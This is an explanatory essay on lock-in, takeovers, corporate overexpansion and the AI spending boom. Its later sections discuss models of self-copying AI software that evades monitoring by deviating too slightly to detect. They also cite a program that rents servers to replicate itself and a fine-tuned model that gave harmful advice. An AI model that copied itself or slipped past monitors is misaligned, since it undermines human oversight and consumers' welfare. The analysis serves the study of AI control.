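Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's 1983 account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Typists then learned the layout, employers bought machines to suit them, and manufacturers followed. Arthur called QWERTY plainly inefficient for modern typing and cited a report that the Dvorak layout of 1932 was 35 percent faster.

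The evidence that the Dvorak layout is better than QWERTY is weak. August Dvorak was involved in the US Navy trial of the 1940s that his supporters usually cite, and a trial for the US government in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. If the gain is small, typists may keep QWERTY because learning another layout is not worth the trouble. Showing that a market has locked in an inferior product requires evidence that a better one exists and that its benefits exceed the cost of switching.

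Videotape is a similar case, in which VHS beat Beta. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur wrote his 1983 paper, calls Beta the technologically better format, but early VHS cassettes recorded for longer, which mattered to customers who wanted to tape a whole film. Arthur also suggested that steam cars might have been better than gasoline cars if engineers had developed them as fully. He relied partly on a 1970 NASA study, which estimated that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a gasoline engine and cost no more to fuel, making it roughly as good but not clearly better.

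Chance also doesn't explain all of these examples. Arthur wrote that most real cases differ from his model because people adopt a technology for good reasons and keep it after conditions change. QWERTY solved a problem with jamming before it became a habit. The disputes don't affect his mathematics, but they weaken the claim that inferior products often win by luck.

Early leaders sometimes lose even in markets with strong increasing returns. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile of the economist, gives Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista as examples of how a company that gets ahead can come to dominate. But Facebook and Google both started later than the rivals they defeated. Their success is evidence that the first firm to become large is not safe, although they may have locked in their markets afterwards.

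### Turnover among leading AI models

AI companies have spent heavily to get ahead, partly in the hope that a lead will last. Epoch AI, a research organization, has tracked which language model ranks highest on its index, which combines more than 50 tests of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, 17 other models took the lead, typically for about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

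An early lead in quality thus did not stop rivals from catching up. If being first had made the next model much easier to build, OpenAI should have followed GPT-4's long lead with another.

The count includes some changes in the lead that hardly matter. Epoch AI treats any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and it sometimes revises old scores. It also tracks models instead of companies. When o1 took the lead in December 2024, it replaced o1-mini, another OpenAI model, so OpenAI led without a break for 194 days. The lead has passed between countries even less often. A separate Epoch comparison found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States.

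More importantly, the index does not measure customers or revenue. Arthur's model predicts that people will keep choosing a popular product after a better one appears. If customers stayed where they were while the best model changed every seven weeks, that would be a sign of lock-in. Epoch's count would be the same if they moved to each new leader, in which case a company's early size would protect it very little.

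## Takeovers as a check on managers who overexpand

A company that comes to dominate its market by growing large early may end up with more cash than good projects. Its rivals are too weak to stop its managers from spending the surplus on expansion, and lenders and new investors can't stop them either, because the company doesn't need their money. But its shareholders can sell their shares to someone who will replace the managers.

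Henry Manne based his theory of takeovers in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965) on the assumption that a company's share price closely follows the quality of its management. If managers use the company's assets poorly, the price falls. A buyer can then acquire enough shares to control the company, put better managers in charge and profit when the price recovers. Manne called this competition to run companies the "market for corporate control."

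Such a market would select against growth-seeking even where growth-seeking firms win customers. Tile maker B outgrew A, although B's capital was worth much less to its owners than A's was to its owners. In Manne's theory, B's low share price would attract a buyer long before B took over the industry, and the buyer would keep B's plants but run them for profit instead of growth.

### What a buyer could gain from Birch

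Free cash flow is the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. Birch has $60 million of it. If its managers invest that money at a 5 percent return when the firm's cost of capital is 10 percent, the earnings are worth only $30 million.

Suppose that Birch finds no more good projects after this year. If it were well run, it would pay out the $60 million now and earn $108 million a year from next year on, so it would be worth $1,140 million. If investors expect the managers to waste this year's free cash flow and then stop, they would value it at $1,110 million. A buyer who took control before the managers spent the cash could recover the $30 million difference. The bid would be profitable only if the premium over the market price, plus bankers' and lawyers' fees, came to less than $30 million.

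The gain is larger if investors expect the managers to put $60 million into 5 percent projects every year.

| Years of overinvestment that investors expect | Value lost | Value of Birch under its managers | Highest premium a buyer could afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | $1,110 million | 3% |
| 5 | $125 million | $1,015 million | 12% |
| 10 | $203 million | $937 million | 22% |
| Forever | $330 million | $810 million | 41% |

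In the mid-1980s, buyers who took American companies private paid an average premium of more than 50 percent. With a premium that high, Birch's managers could overinvest forever without attracting a bid, unless the buyer also expected to gain from lower taxes or other savings. The threat of a takeover limits growth-seeking but doesn't eliminate it, and managers have more room to overinvest when a bid costs more.

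### Jensen and the oil companies

The figure for premiums comes from *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986). Jensen argued that the firms with the most free cash flow face the weakest competition for customers, since heavy competition would leave them without the surplus. These firms therefore depend more on takeovers to restrain their managers.

His main example was the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, and companies expanded because they expected it to keep rising. Then consumption fell, while interest rates and the cost of finding oil went up. The industry now had too many refineries and too much oil in reserve, but its profits were high because the oil it had already found was worth so much more. Like Birch, the companies earned a high return on their existing assets and a low one on new projects.

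In 1984, the ten largest oil companies had a cash flow of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the 200 companies in a business magazine's survey. They kept spending heavily on exploration. Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent finding and developing oil brought in future cash worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. Birch's bad projects return 50 cents on the same measure. Investors seem to have noticed, because oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration and rise when they announced less. Other industrial companies' shares reacted the opposite way to news about investment.

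Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen ranks these among the worst acquisitions of the decade, which he blames partly on bad luck. He adds that they at least put cash in the hands of the acquired companies' shareholders, who might use it better than the oil companies would have.

Takeovers then forced the industry to shrink. Shareholders gained more than $17 billion from three mergers, in which Chevron bought Gulf, Texaco bought Getty and DuPont bought Conoco. Phillips and Unocal avoided being taken over, but only by cutting investment and buying back a large part of their own shares. Arco did the same voluntarily. Shareholders in Phillips, Unocal and Arco gained between 20 and 35 percent.

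The gains are changes in share prices, so they measure what investors expected, not what the companies later earned. Some of the gains may also have come from lower taxes or weaker competition. But tax savings do not explain why share prices fell when companies announced more exploration, and that fall is more direct evidence that managers were investing too much.

### Debt as a remedy

A takeover is an expensive way to get cash out of a company. Managers could promise higher dividends, but they can break that promise later. Jensen thought debt was a better commitment because lenders can take a company to bankruptcy court if it doesn't pay.

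Suppose Birch borrows $600 million at 10 percent and gives it all to its shareholders. From next year on, it owes $60 million a year in interest, which takes all the money its managers would have put into projects returning 5 percent. They can still fund a good project by raising money from investors, who will want to know what the money is for.

Jensen reports that share prices rose by an average of 21.9 percent in two days when companies exchanged their shares for debt, and fell by 9.9 percent when they exchanged debt for shares. He recognized that debt does little good in a fast-growing company with no free cash flow, and that it makes bankruptcy more likely. Before it took on debt, Birch could have survived a year with only $50 million of profit, but now it could not pay its interest in such a year. Using debt to curb overexpansion therefore removes the reserve that kept some of Dutta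 and Radner's firms alive. Few companies taken private with heavy debt had gone bankrupt by 1986, but Jensen wrote that a real test would have to wait for another recession.

### Do buyers pick the firms that overexpand?

Mitchell and Lehn (1990), in *Do Bad Bidders Become Good Targets?*, tested whether takeovers punish companies for making bad acquisitions. They looked at how share prices reacted when American companies announced acquisitions in the 1980s. Prices fell on average for companies that later became takeover targets, and rose for companies that did not. The worse the reaction, the more likely the company was to receive a takeover bid later.

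Lang, Stulz and Walkling's *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis* (1991) supports another part of Jensen's theory. It sorts bidders by Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A low q suggests that investors see few good projects in the firm. Investors reacted worse to takeover bids by low-q firms when those firms had more cash flow, but this pattern did not appear among high-q bidders.

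However, ordinary investment does not seem to attract buyers in the same way. Dickerson, Gibson and Tsakalotos (1998), in *Takeover Risk and the Market for Corporate Control*, followed publicly traded British manufacturers through the 1970s and 1980s, when buyers acquired 36 percent of the sample. A firm whose profitability was one standard deviation above average was about 24 percent less likely to become a target in a given year than an otherwise similar average firm. If Jensen is right, firms with few good projects should be more likely to become targets when they invest more. But Dickerson and colleagues found that among the fifth of firms with the lowest q each year, those that invested more were, if anything, less likely to become targets.

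One suggested explanation is that q may be a poor guide to a firm's prospects. Another possible explanation is that acquisitions are easier to judge than factories. A company has to announce the price of a large acquisition, and investors judge it within days. A poor investment in one plant among fifty may never become public, because the profits of the other plants hide it. If so, the takeover market restrains managers who expand by buying other companies more than it restrains those who build too much.

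### Size as protection

Ajit Singh tested whether the takeover market acts as a form of natural selection, first in a 1971 book and then in *Take-Overs, Economic Natural Selection, and the Theory of the Firm* (1975). He used the accounts of several hundred publicly traded British companies. If takeovers select for profit, buyers should be more profitable than the companies they acquire, acquired companies should be less profitable than those that stay independent, and profits should improve after the takeover.

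*Takeovers after Takeovers* (Cosh and Hughes, 2008) reviews his results. The acquired companies were less profitable on average than those that stayed independent, but the two groups overlapped so much that profitability hardly helped to tell them apart. Using profitability to sort the companies of 1967–70 into the two groups would have misclassified 46 percent of them, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If profitability was normally distributed and equally spread in both groups, this error rate implies that the acquired companies were on average only about a fifth of a standard deviation less profitable.

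Size distinguished the groups better. It also separated buyers from the companies they bought more clearly than profitability did.

| How far acquired companies were below their buyers, in standard deviations | 1955–60 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Growth | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Profitability over two years | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The 1967–70 differences in growth and profitability are small enough to be due to chance. Singh's results imply that an unprofitable company could protect itself better against takeover by growing than by becoming more profitable, and that the fastest way to grow might be to take over other companies. In that case, takeovers would help growth-seeking managers keep their jobs.

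Takeovers in the 1955–60 sample did not improve profits either. Three years afterwards, 77 percent of the merged companies were less profitable, relative to their industries, than the two companies had been before. But Cosh, Hughes and colleagues (1996) point out in *Takeovers, institutional investment and the persistence of profits* that this comparison is unfair to the buyers. Many buyers start with unusually high profits, which tend to fall back towards the industry average even without a takeover.

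The finding about size also needs qualifying, because *Size, Market Conditions and Takeover Likelihood* finds that medium-sized firms were the most likely targets among 3,105 British firms from 1987 to 2016. Dickerson and colleagues found the same pattern in their earlier data. A small firm that grows to medium size therefore becomes more likely to be taken over, and only growth beyond that point reduces the risk.

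Size protects managers from takeover mainly when buyers can't finance the purchase, because a firm ten times the size of Birch that wasted the same share of its value would offer ten times the gain. Financing large purchases became easier in the 1980s. Jensen, in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, counts 63 American deals worth over a billion dollars in 1985 and 1986, compared with seven in all the years before 1980.

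Singh may also have underestimated the effect of low share prices. If investors expect a bid for a badly run company, they push up its share price, so it no longer looks cheap when the bid comes. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2012) corrects for this and finds that when a firm's valuation drops by the gap between the upper and lower quartiles, its chance of being acquired rises by seven percentage points. That is a large increase compared with the average chance of 6 percent. Earlier studies without the correction had found only a weak effect.

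*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the merger evidence, concludes that the takeover market has no meaningful benefit as a check on managers. That conclusion seems too strong, because studies of completed mergers cannot measure what managers do to avoid a bid, and the oil companies that escaped takeover still cut their investment.

### Why shareholders may refuse a good offer

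Even a well-funded takeover bid may fail, because the shareholders it would help have a reason not to sell. Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed that a company with many small shareholders can be safe from takeover no matter how badly its managers treat them.

Suppose Birch has 10 million shares, and investors expect its managers to overinvest forever. A share is then worth $81 but would be worth $114 under a better owner. A buyer offers $95. A shareholder with a few hundred shares knows that her decision won't affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she does better by keeping her shares, which will be worth $114 each. If everyone reasons this way, nobody sells for less than $114, and at that price the buyer makes no profit on the shares and still has to pay for the bid. So nobody bids, and the shares stay at $81.

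In Grossman and Hart's solution, shareholders agree in advance that a successful buyer may exploit those who refuse to sell. For example, the company's charter might let the buyer take $20 of value per share from them, perhaps by selling some of Birch's assets cheaply to another company the buyer owns. Unsold shares would then be worth only $94, so everyone would accept $95. The buyer would gain $190 million before costs, and the shareholders would still be $14 a share better off than under the old managers.

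A buyer can also profit from shares it already owns. If it quietly bought a tenth of Birch at $81, those shares would gain $33 million in value after the takeover, even if it paid $114 for the rest. But that is a tenth of the value the takeover would restore, so the buyer will not bid if the costs exceed $33 million. *Activism and Takeovers* notes that investors who try to improve a company without buying it face the same problem. An activist who owned 5 percent of Birch and persuaded its managers to pay out the cash would gain $16.5 million, while the other shareholders would gain $313.5 million without doing anything.

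Grossman and Hart assumed that everyone can predict whether a bid will succeed. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares* shows that lower bids can sometimes succeed if the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the buyer will pay $95 for every share it receives, whether or not it gains control, and shareholders think the bid has a 42 percent chance of success. A share they keep is then worth $95 on average, so they may as well sell. But the shares are also worth about $95 on average to the buyer, so it roughly breaks even before costs. Uncertainty therefore helps explain why some low bids succeed, but it is less helpful in explaining why a buyer would make one.

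### What protected managers did

In the second half of the 1980s, many American states made hostile takeovers harder, most importantly through business combination laws. If a buyer acquired a large stake without the board's approval, these laws barred the buyer for several years from merging with the company or selling its major assets. A buyer who had borrowed heavily therefore could not use the company's assets to repay the loan.

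Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to study what managers do when the threat of takeover weakens. Each law covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories are, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare factories in the same state whose parent companies were under different laws.

Companies protected from takeovers opened fewer new plants. They should have opened more if takeovers had been holding back managers who wanted to expand. The companies also closed fewer old plants and paid their workers more, especially white-collar staff, while productivity and profitability fell. The managers seem to have used their freedom to avoid difficult decisions and conflicts with their employees.

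This is the best evidence that many managers do not want growth as much as Jensen supposed. But companies already had other defenses against hostile buyers, so a new law may have changed little for some of them. A minority of managers may also have expanded, which the average would not show. Still, the evidence suggests that the same lack of control can produce either wasteful firms or growth-seeking ones, and that wasteful firms may be more common.

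In *Free Cash Flow and Takeover Threats*, Oprea (2008) tested the effect of a takeover threat in the laboratory. Each experimental firm had one manager and one investor. Cash flowed in at random, and the manager decided how much to withdraw and how to divide it between herself and the investor. If the cash ran out, the firm closed. In some sessions, the investor could sell the firm at a fixed price at any time, which ended the manager's job.

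Managers treated investors worse when the firm had a high cash flow, as Jensen predicted. The threat of a sale reduced this problem in firms with high cash flow. In firms with low cash flow, it did not reduce the problem and did some harm. A manager should have withdrawn nothing until the firm had a safe reserve, but then the investor had no sign that the manager would ever share the money. To look generous, some managers therefore paid out cash too early, which left the firm less able to survive losses.

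In *The takeover game*, Füllbrunn and Haruvy (2014) found similar behavior in a market where shareholders could trade. Managers paid dividends to win shareholders' trust, particularly in periods when a takeover offer was due.

Neither experiment shows that takeovers restrain growth-seeking in particular. Oprea's managers could not expand, so they could misuse cash only by taking it. His investors could sell the whole firm at once, which removes the problem that Grossman and Hart described. His experiment does show that a credible takeover threat can change how managers use spare cash even if nobody carries it out.

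### Founders with extra votes

Keeping most of the votes can protect founders more completely than any of these laws. In most American companies, each share carries one vote. *One Share One Vote and Dual Class Shares in the Laboratory* (2022) cites a report that 89 percent of the companies that first sold shares to the public in 2018 followed this rule. The others issue a second class of shares with more votes, usually for the founders.

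If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only one share in eleven to hold half the votes. He can then reject any bid. He also bears only one-eleventh of any loss from overexpansion. If he ran Birch, its $30 million loss would cost him $2.7 million, so he would make the extra investment if running a larger company were worth more than that to him.

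Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, both have a class of shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its shares, so no buyer could take over the company without his consent, however low its share price fell. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the votes at Alphabet.

Extra votes may also help a profit maximizer. The managers of Oprea's poorer firms made early payouts to please investors. A founder who cannot lose his job does not need to do this, so he can wait for projects that take ten years to pay off. The result depends on the founder's goals.

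### Is the AI building boom overexpansion?

The largest technology companies are now spending more on data centers and chips than the oil companies of the 1980s had in total cash flow. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025. Some have since raised their plans. In July, Fortune reported planned spending of about $220 billion for Amazon, and SiliconANGLE reported $195 billion to $205 billion for Alphabet.

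Several of Jensen's warning signs are present. The companies' established businesses, such as search advertising and office software, are very profitable and can pay for projects that might not attract investors on their own. SiliconANGLE also reported that Alphabet's share price fell when it raised its spending plan, as oil companies' share prices did when they announced more exploration. Customers' gains from AI are uncertain. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 37 percent of the firms it surveyed reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share no higher than a year earlier.

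As a rough calculation, suppose all $725 billion buys equipment that lasts five years, and the cost of capital is 10 percent. The companies must then earn about $191 billion a year from the equipment after running costs. If it lasts ten years, $118 billion is enough. The following year's spending will need its own return on top of this.

For comparison, Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. Reuters reported in August, also citing a source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Together, these two leading AI developers take in about $135 billion a year before costs. The comparison is loose because the four companies also use their data centers for advertising, shopping and ordinary business computing, and serve many customers besides these two.

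The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was just over $20 billion in 2025 and has since more than tripled, if the latest report is right. A company that expects such growth to continue for even two more years could reasonably build ahead of demand, just as a battery maker can sell below cost while it is learning.

A low return can also be worth accepting if a company would otherwise lose existing business. Suppose Birch's $60 million investment earns only $3 million a year in new profit, but without it a rival would take away $4 million a year of the profit Birch already makes. The investment is then worth $7 million a year to Birch, a return of almost 12 percent. All the companies in an industry could invest for this reason and end up with a poor return on their combined spending, even though each was maximizing profit.

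Founder control cannot be the whole explanation, because Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share, and Amazon's plan is the larger of the two individual plans given above. Singh found that size protects managers from takeover, and these companies are so valuable that hardly anyone could finance a hostile bid for them. Lenders are also a weak check, since a company with large advertising profits can repay its bonds even if its data centers earn 3 percent.

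Outsiders cannot tell from total profits whether the technology companies are maximizing profit or seeking growth, because the companies do not publish the return on their latest data centers. The oil companies showed that they were seeking growth when they kept exploring after returns had fallen. A lasting fall in the return on new data centers would test the technology companies in a similar way. Profit maximizers would cut their spending and pay out the cash, while growth-seeking firms would keep building or look for something else to buy.

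## Machines that produce copies of themselves

A takeover can stop growth-seeking managers because the buyer can replace them. It would not help if the growth-seeking came from the software in a firm's machines, because the buyer would acquire the same machines. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which every firm maximizes profit, but the software in its machines turns part of the firm's output into more machines that run the same software.

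### An economy with one machine

Firms use machines and electricity to produce output, which can become consumer goods or new machines. A new machine takes as much output as one unit of consumer goods and lasts one generation. The firm chooses how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software determines what it makes. The machine first builds a fixed number of new machines, then puts any remaining output into consumer goods. Every new machine carries an exact copy of the software.

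Suppose that total output is:

output = 4 × machines × electricity ÷ (machines + electricity)

The supply of electricity is fixed at 1. (Ely and Szentes also require the first small amount of each input to be extremely productive. This simpler function does not meet that condition, but the example doesn't need it.)

| Machines | Output | Output needed to replace the machines | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|
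| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Consumers do best with one machine, which replaces itself and makes one unit of goods. (One machine here could stand for a million.) A second machine would add 0.67 units of output but take 1 unit to replace, so software that builds it expands too far in the same sense as a growth-seeking firm does.

If the price of goods is 1, competition also sets the prices of machines and electricity at 1. A firm pays 2 for a machine and its electricity, and sells a new machine and a unit of goods for 2. Its revenue just covers its costs, as is usual in a competitive market.

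### A variant that makes 1.1 copies

Suppose an error changes the software on a few machines so that each makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of goods. A firm that owns one still sells 2 units of output at a price of 1, so its profit doesn't change and it has no reason to object. If nobody detects the variant, the number of machines with it grows by 10 percent a generation.

The table shows what happens if 1 percent of machines start with the variant, and firms run every machine and divide the electricity equally.

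| Generation | Variant machines | All machines | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 1.17 | 2.16 | 0.45 |
| 55 | 1.85 | 2.84 | 0.04 |
| End state | 2.01 | 3.00 | 0 |

Consumers hardly notice for 30 generations. As the number of machines grows, each gets less electricity and makes less. Goods disappear first because the software builds machines before it makes anything else. In the end there are three machines, and each uses a third of the electricity to make one new machine and nothing else.

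A third of these machines still run the original software. With so little electricity, they need their entire output to replace themselves. Software that had them make some goods instead would die out, because they would build too few replacements.

Ely and Szentes find the possible equilibria rather than tracing such a path. They then ask which equilibria are evolutionarily stable when the software of a few machines changes slightly. Which ones are stable depends on what buyers know about the software.

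### When buyers can read the software

If everyone can see exactly what each machine's software does, each kind of machine can have its own price. Suppose a machine that makes 1.1 copies and its copies are all worth nothing. Its owner could sell only the 0.9 units of goods but would pay 1 for electricity, so the owner leaves the machine switched off. The variant stops spreading, and the efficient economy is stable.

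An ordinary discount for inferior machines would not have this effect, because the price must fall much further. An owner earns 0.9 from the goods plus 1.1 times the price of a machine, and will pay 1 for electricity if that total exceeds 1. The owner therefore keeps the machine running until its price falls below about 0.09, a drop of 91 percent. For a variant that makes 1.01 copies, the price must fall below 0.01.

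Buyers must also expect other buyers to refuse the copies. If everyone pays 1 for the variant, firms break even on it and it spreads, even though everyone can see what it does. Ely and Szentes prove that prices can keep self-promoting software from spreading when it is transparent, but they don't prove that the market will settle on those prices.

Transparency works in the opposite direction in a duopoly, where a growth-seeking firm gains because its rival can see its objective and retreats.

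### When buyers cannot read the software

If nobody can tell the machines apart, they all have the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. The efficient economy is still an equilibrium, but any variant that makes slightly more copies can invade it. The only stable outcome has no consumption. In the example, this is the economy of three machines, where both machines and electricity are worthless.

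*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes this as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. According to the theorem, a competitive market under certain conditions reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. It fails here because buyers cannot tell which machines waste output on copies, so they cannot pay less for those machines.

Hadfield and Koh also explain why current AI is much closer to the opaque case than to the transparent one. Engineers train language models instead of writing their rules, which makes the models' goals hard to identify. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws. The model then advised a user with marital problems to hire an assassin, which the original model did not do. A change made for one purpose can therefore affect behavior that nobody meant to change or thought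 to check.

### Why good monitoring is not enough

Even if nobody can understand the software, firms may be able to measure what it produces. In the third version of the model, a buyer sees a reading before paying for a machine:

reading = number of machines the seller's machine made + error

Suppose errors never exceed 0.1 in either direction. The original software makes one copy, so its readings are always between 0.9 and 1.1, and any higher reading must come from a variant. Buyers trust every reading within the range, because in equilibrium all machines have the original software.

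To see whether a variant can spread under the harshest treatment, Ely and Szentes suppose that firms destroy all of a machine's copies when its reading is too high. The variant then grows by this factor each generation:

growth factor = copies made × chance that the reading is within the range

Suppose the likelihood of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1. The chance of catching a variant is then 50 times the square of its number of extra copies, for up to 0.1 extra copies.

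| Copies per machine | Chance of detection | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | −45% |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | −8% |
| 1.02 | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | +0.095% |

Monitoring stops the 1.1 variant but not the 1.01 variant. Reducing the extra copies from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the copying advantage by ten and the chance of detection by a hundred. For small enough deviations, the expected penalty is therefore smaller than the advantage.

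The general proof uses the same comparison. Let a be the largest possible error, G(x) the probability that the error is at most x, and g its density, which measures how likely errors close to a given size are. A variant that makes h copies grows by a factor of at least h × G(1 + a − h), which equals 1 when h is 1. The slope of this expression is:

slope = G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from being caught more often. As h approaches 1, the first term approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. The slope is then positive, so some variant slightly above 1 always spreads. The zero-consumption outcome is again the only stable one, however accurate the readings are.

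### How long it would take

The theorem has no time scale. More accurate readings leave only smaller variants, which spread more slowly. The next table keeps the same pattern of errors and shows how long the most successful variant takes to grow from 1 percent of the machines to half.

| Largest error | Variants that can spread | Fastest growth per generation | Generations to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
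| 0.1 | Up to 1.02 copies | 0.5% | 930 |
| 0.01 | Up to 1.0002 copies | 0.005% | 92,000 |
| 0.001 | Up to 1.000002 copies | 0.00005% | 9.2 million |

If a generation lasts a day, these times are about two and a half years, 250 years and 25,000 years. Making the readings ten times as accurate gives people a hundred times as long to respond. Ely and Szentes are right that the efficient economy is unstable in all three cases, but in the third the instability would hardly matter. The calculation assumes that firms destroy every machine they catch, and variants can spread faster if they don't.

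### Very small deviations

The result requires variants whose deviations are too small for the monitoring to detect. A machine that builds a single successor cannot build 1.0002 of them. It could build two successors once in 5,000 generations, but its reading would then be close to 2 and buyers would notice. Very small deviations are more plausible where each machine makes millions of chips or parts, because a few extra are easy to overlook.

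The distribution of errors also matters. Ely and Szentes assume that its density is continuous, so the largest possible errors are vanishingly rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely instead, the chance of catching a variant is five times its extra copies. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is then caught 5 percent of the time, and its numbers shrink by 4 percent a generation. Every other variant shrinks too, so the claim that any noise at all destabilizes the efficient economy is too strong. It still holds for most realistic measurements, because very large errors are usually rare.

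### Family records

Buyers in the model see only one reading, from the machine that made the one for sale. They might do better by averaging readings from the whole family, because errors tend to cancel out. With errors of up to 0.1, an average of 150 readings would make the 1.01 variant stand out by three standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A family descended from one altered machine would have only two or three living members by the time it produced that many readings.

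Detecting a variant that makes 1.001 copies would take 15,000 readings, but the family would still have only about 16 members by then. A complete record could reveal small deviations long before they affected consumption. Each check would also wrongly reject about one compliant family in 740. The method would fail if the errors were not independent, as when one faulty meter measured the whole family.

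The buyers must also be willing to act on suspicion. In the model, they are certain that a machine has the original software if a machine with that software could give the same reading, however unusual. Even a suspicious buyer would have little reason to refuse the machine, since a firm breaks even on a variant as long as it can sell the copies at full price. So a family record protects consumers only if buyers believe that other buyers will use it too.

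### Inexact copies

Ely and Szentes assume that people cannot modify the software and that every machine copies it exactly. The success of the smallest variants depends heavily on these assumptions. Among variants with errors of up to 0.1, the best gains only 0.5 percent a generation. All of these variants would become less common if firms installed the original software from a trusted master copy on one new machine in a hundred, chosen at random. Copying errors that restored the original software would have the same effect. Firms would still have to destroy the machines they caught, because reinstalling the software on so few machines would not stop a 1.1 variant.

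But selection can work without exact copying, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed with groups of 20 AI agents. The agents all used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, they answered an arithmetic question. When an agent ran out of money, a new one replaced it, with instructions rewritten from those of a successful agent.

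In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Average response length fell from 309 tokens to 160. The market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy, but accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. In another market, where wrong answers cost 500 units and tokens were free, accuracy rose to 94 percent. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback, so selection caused the differences between these markets.

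The experiment supports the idea that competition can destroy something valuable when prices don't reflect it. Accuracy in the first market resembles consumer goods in Ely and Szentes's economy, because nobody pays for keeping it. However, selection was very strong. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and used up its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth round. Rewriting the instructions may also have changed behavior by itself. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, but with only ten runs, this could have been chance. Changes that large between generations would outweigh a half-percent advantage.

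Inheritance may also be less random than the model assumes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing AI systems, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later systems inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Lamarckian inheritance could make monitoring less effective. If a system learned which readings buyers accept and passed that knowledge on, its descendants might make many more copies and still appear normal.

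### Who pays for the electricity

In the model, firms control the electricity, which Ely and Szentes describe as a best case for humans. This control does not help when the software is opaque, because firms willingly power the variants. It matters when the software is transparent, because the variant stops spreading only if its owner switches it off.

Software may be able to buy some of what it needs to copy itself. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a program that pays for commercial servers in Bitcoin and runs new copies of itself on them. Switching off one machine would not stop a variant that rented others.

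Having to pay for electricity would still limit a machine that copies itself. In the efficient economy, a machine that buys one unit of electricity makes 2 units of output and has 1 left after paying for it, which is just enough for one copy. Buying more or less electricity would leave it with less. If nobody buys its copies, a machine that covers its own costs can at most replace itself. This limit disappears if the software can steal electricity or persuade investors to cover its losses.

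Rising costs offer less protection. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post about an earlier draft, suggests that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. Costs already rise in the example because more machines share the same electricity. This limits the economy to three machines, but by then consumption is zero.

The post also suggests better contracts between people and machines. In the model, the software follows a fixed rule, so no payment could change what it does. A contract might work with an AI system that responds to rewards, but the reward would have to depend on something people can measure, so the problem of monitoring would remain.

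### A limit on copying

The model has no regulator, and people choose which software to reproduce only by buying machines. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people can select AI systems for traits they want, such as docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market need not favor selfish ones. But firms can select only for traits they notice and care about, and in Ely and Szentes's example, a variant that makes slightly more copies earns them the same profit.

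People have more control when they do the copying themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry compares this to domestication, because people set the tests for current AI systems and decide which ones to reproduce. Ely and Szentes's machines are only partly domesticated, since people buy and power them but the software does the copying.

Researchers disagree about how soon AI might escape such control. Boudry argues that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry exaggerate how close the danger is. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) appeals to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable protection against serious or irreversible harm. They recommend that central human control over the reproduction of AI systems be absolute and complete, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute.

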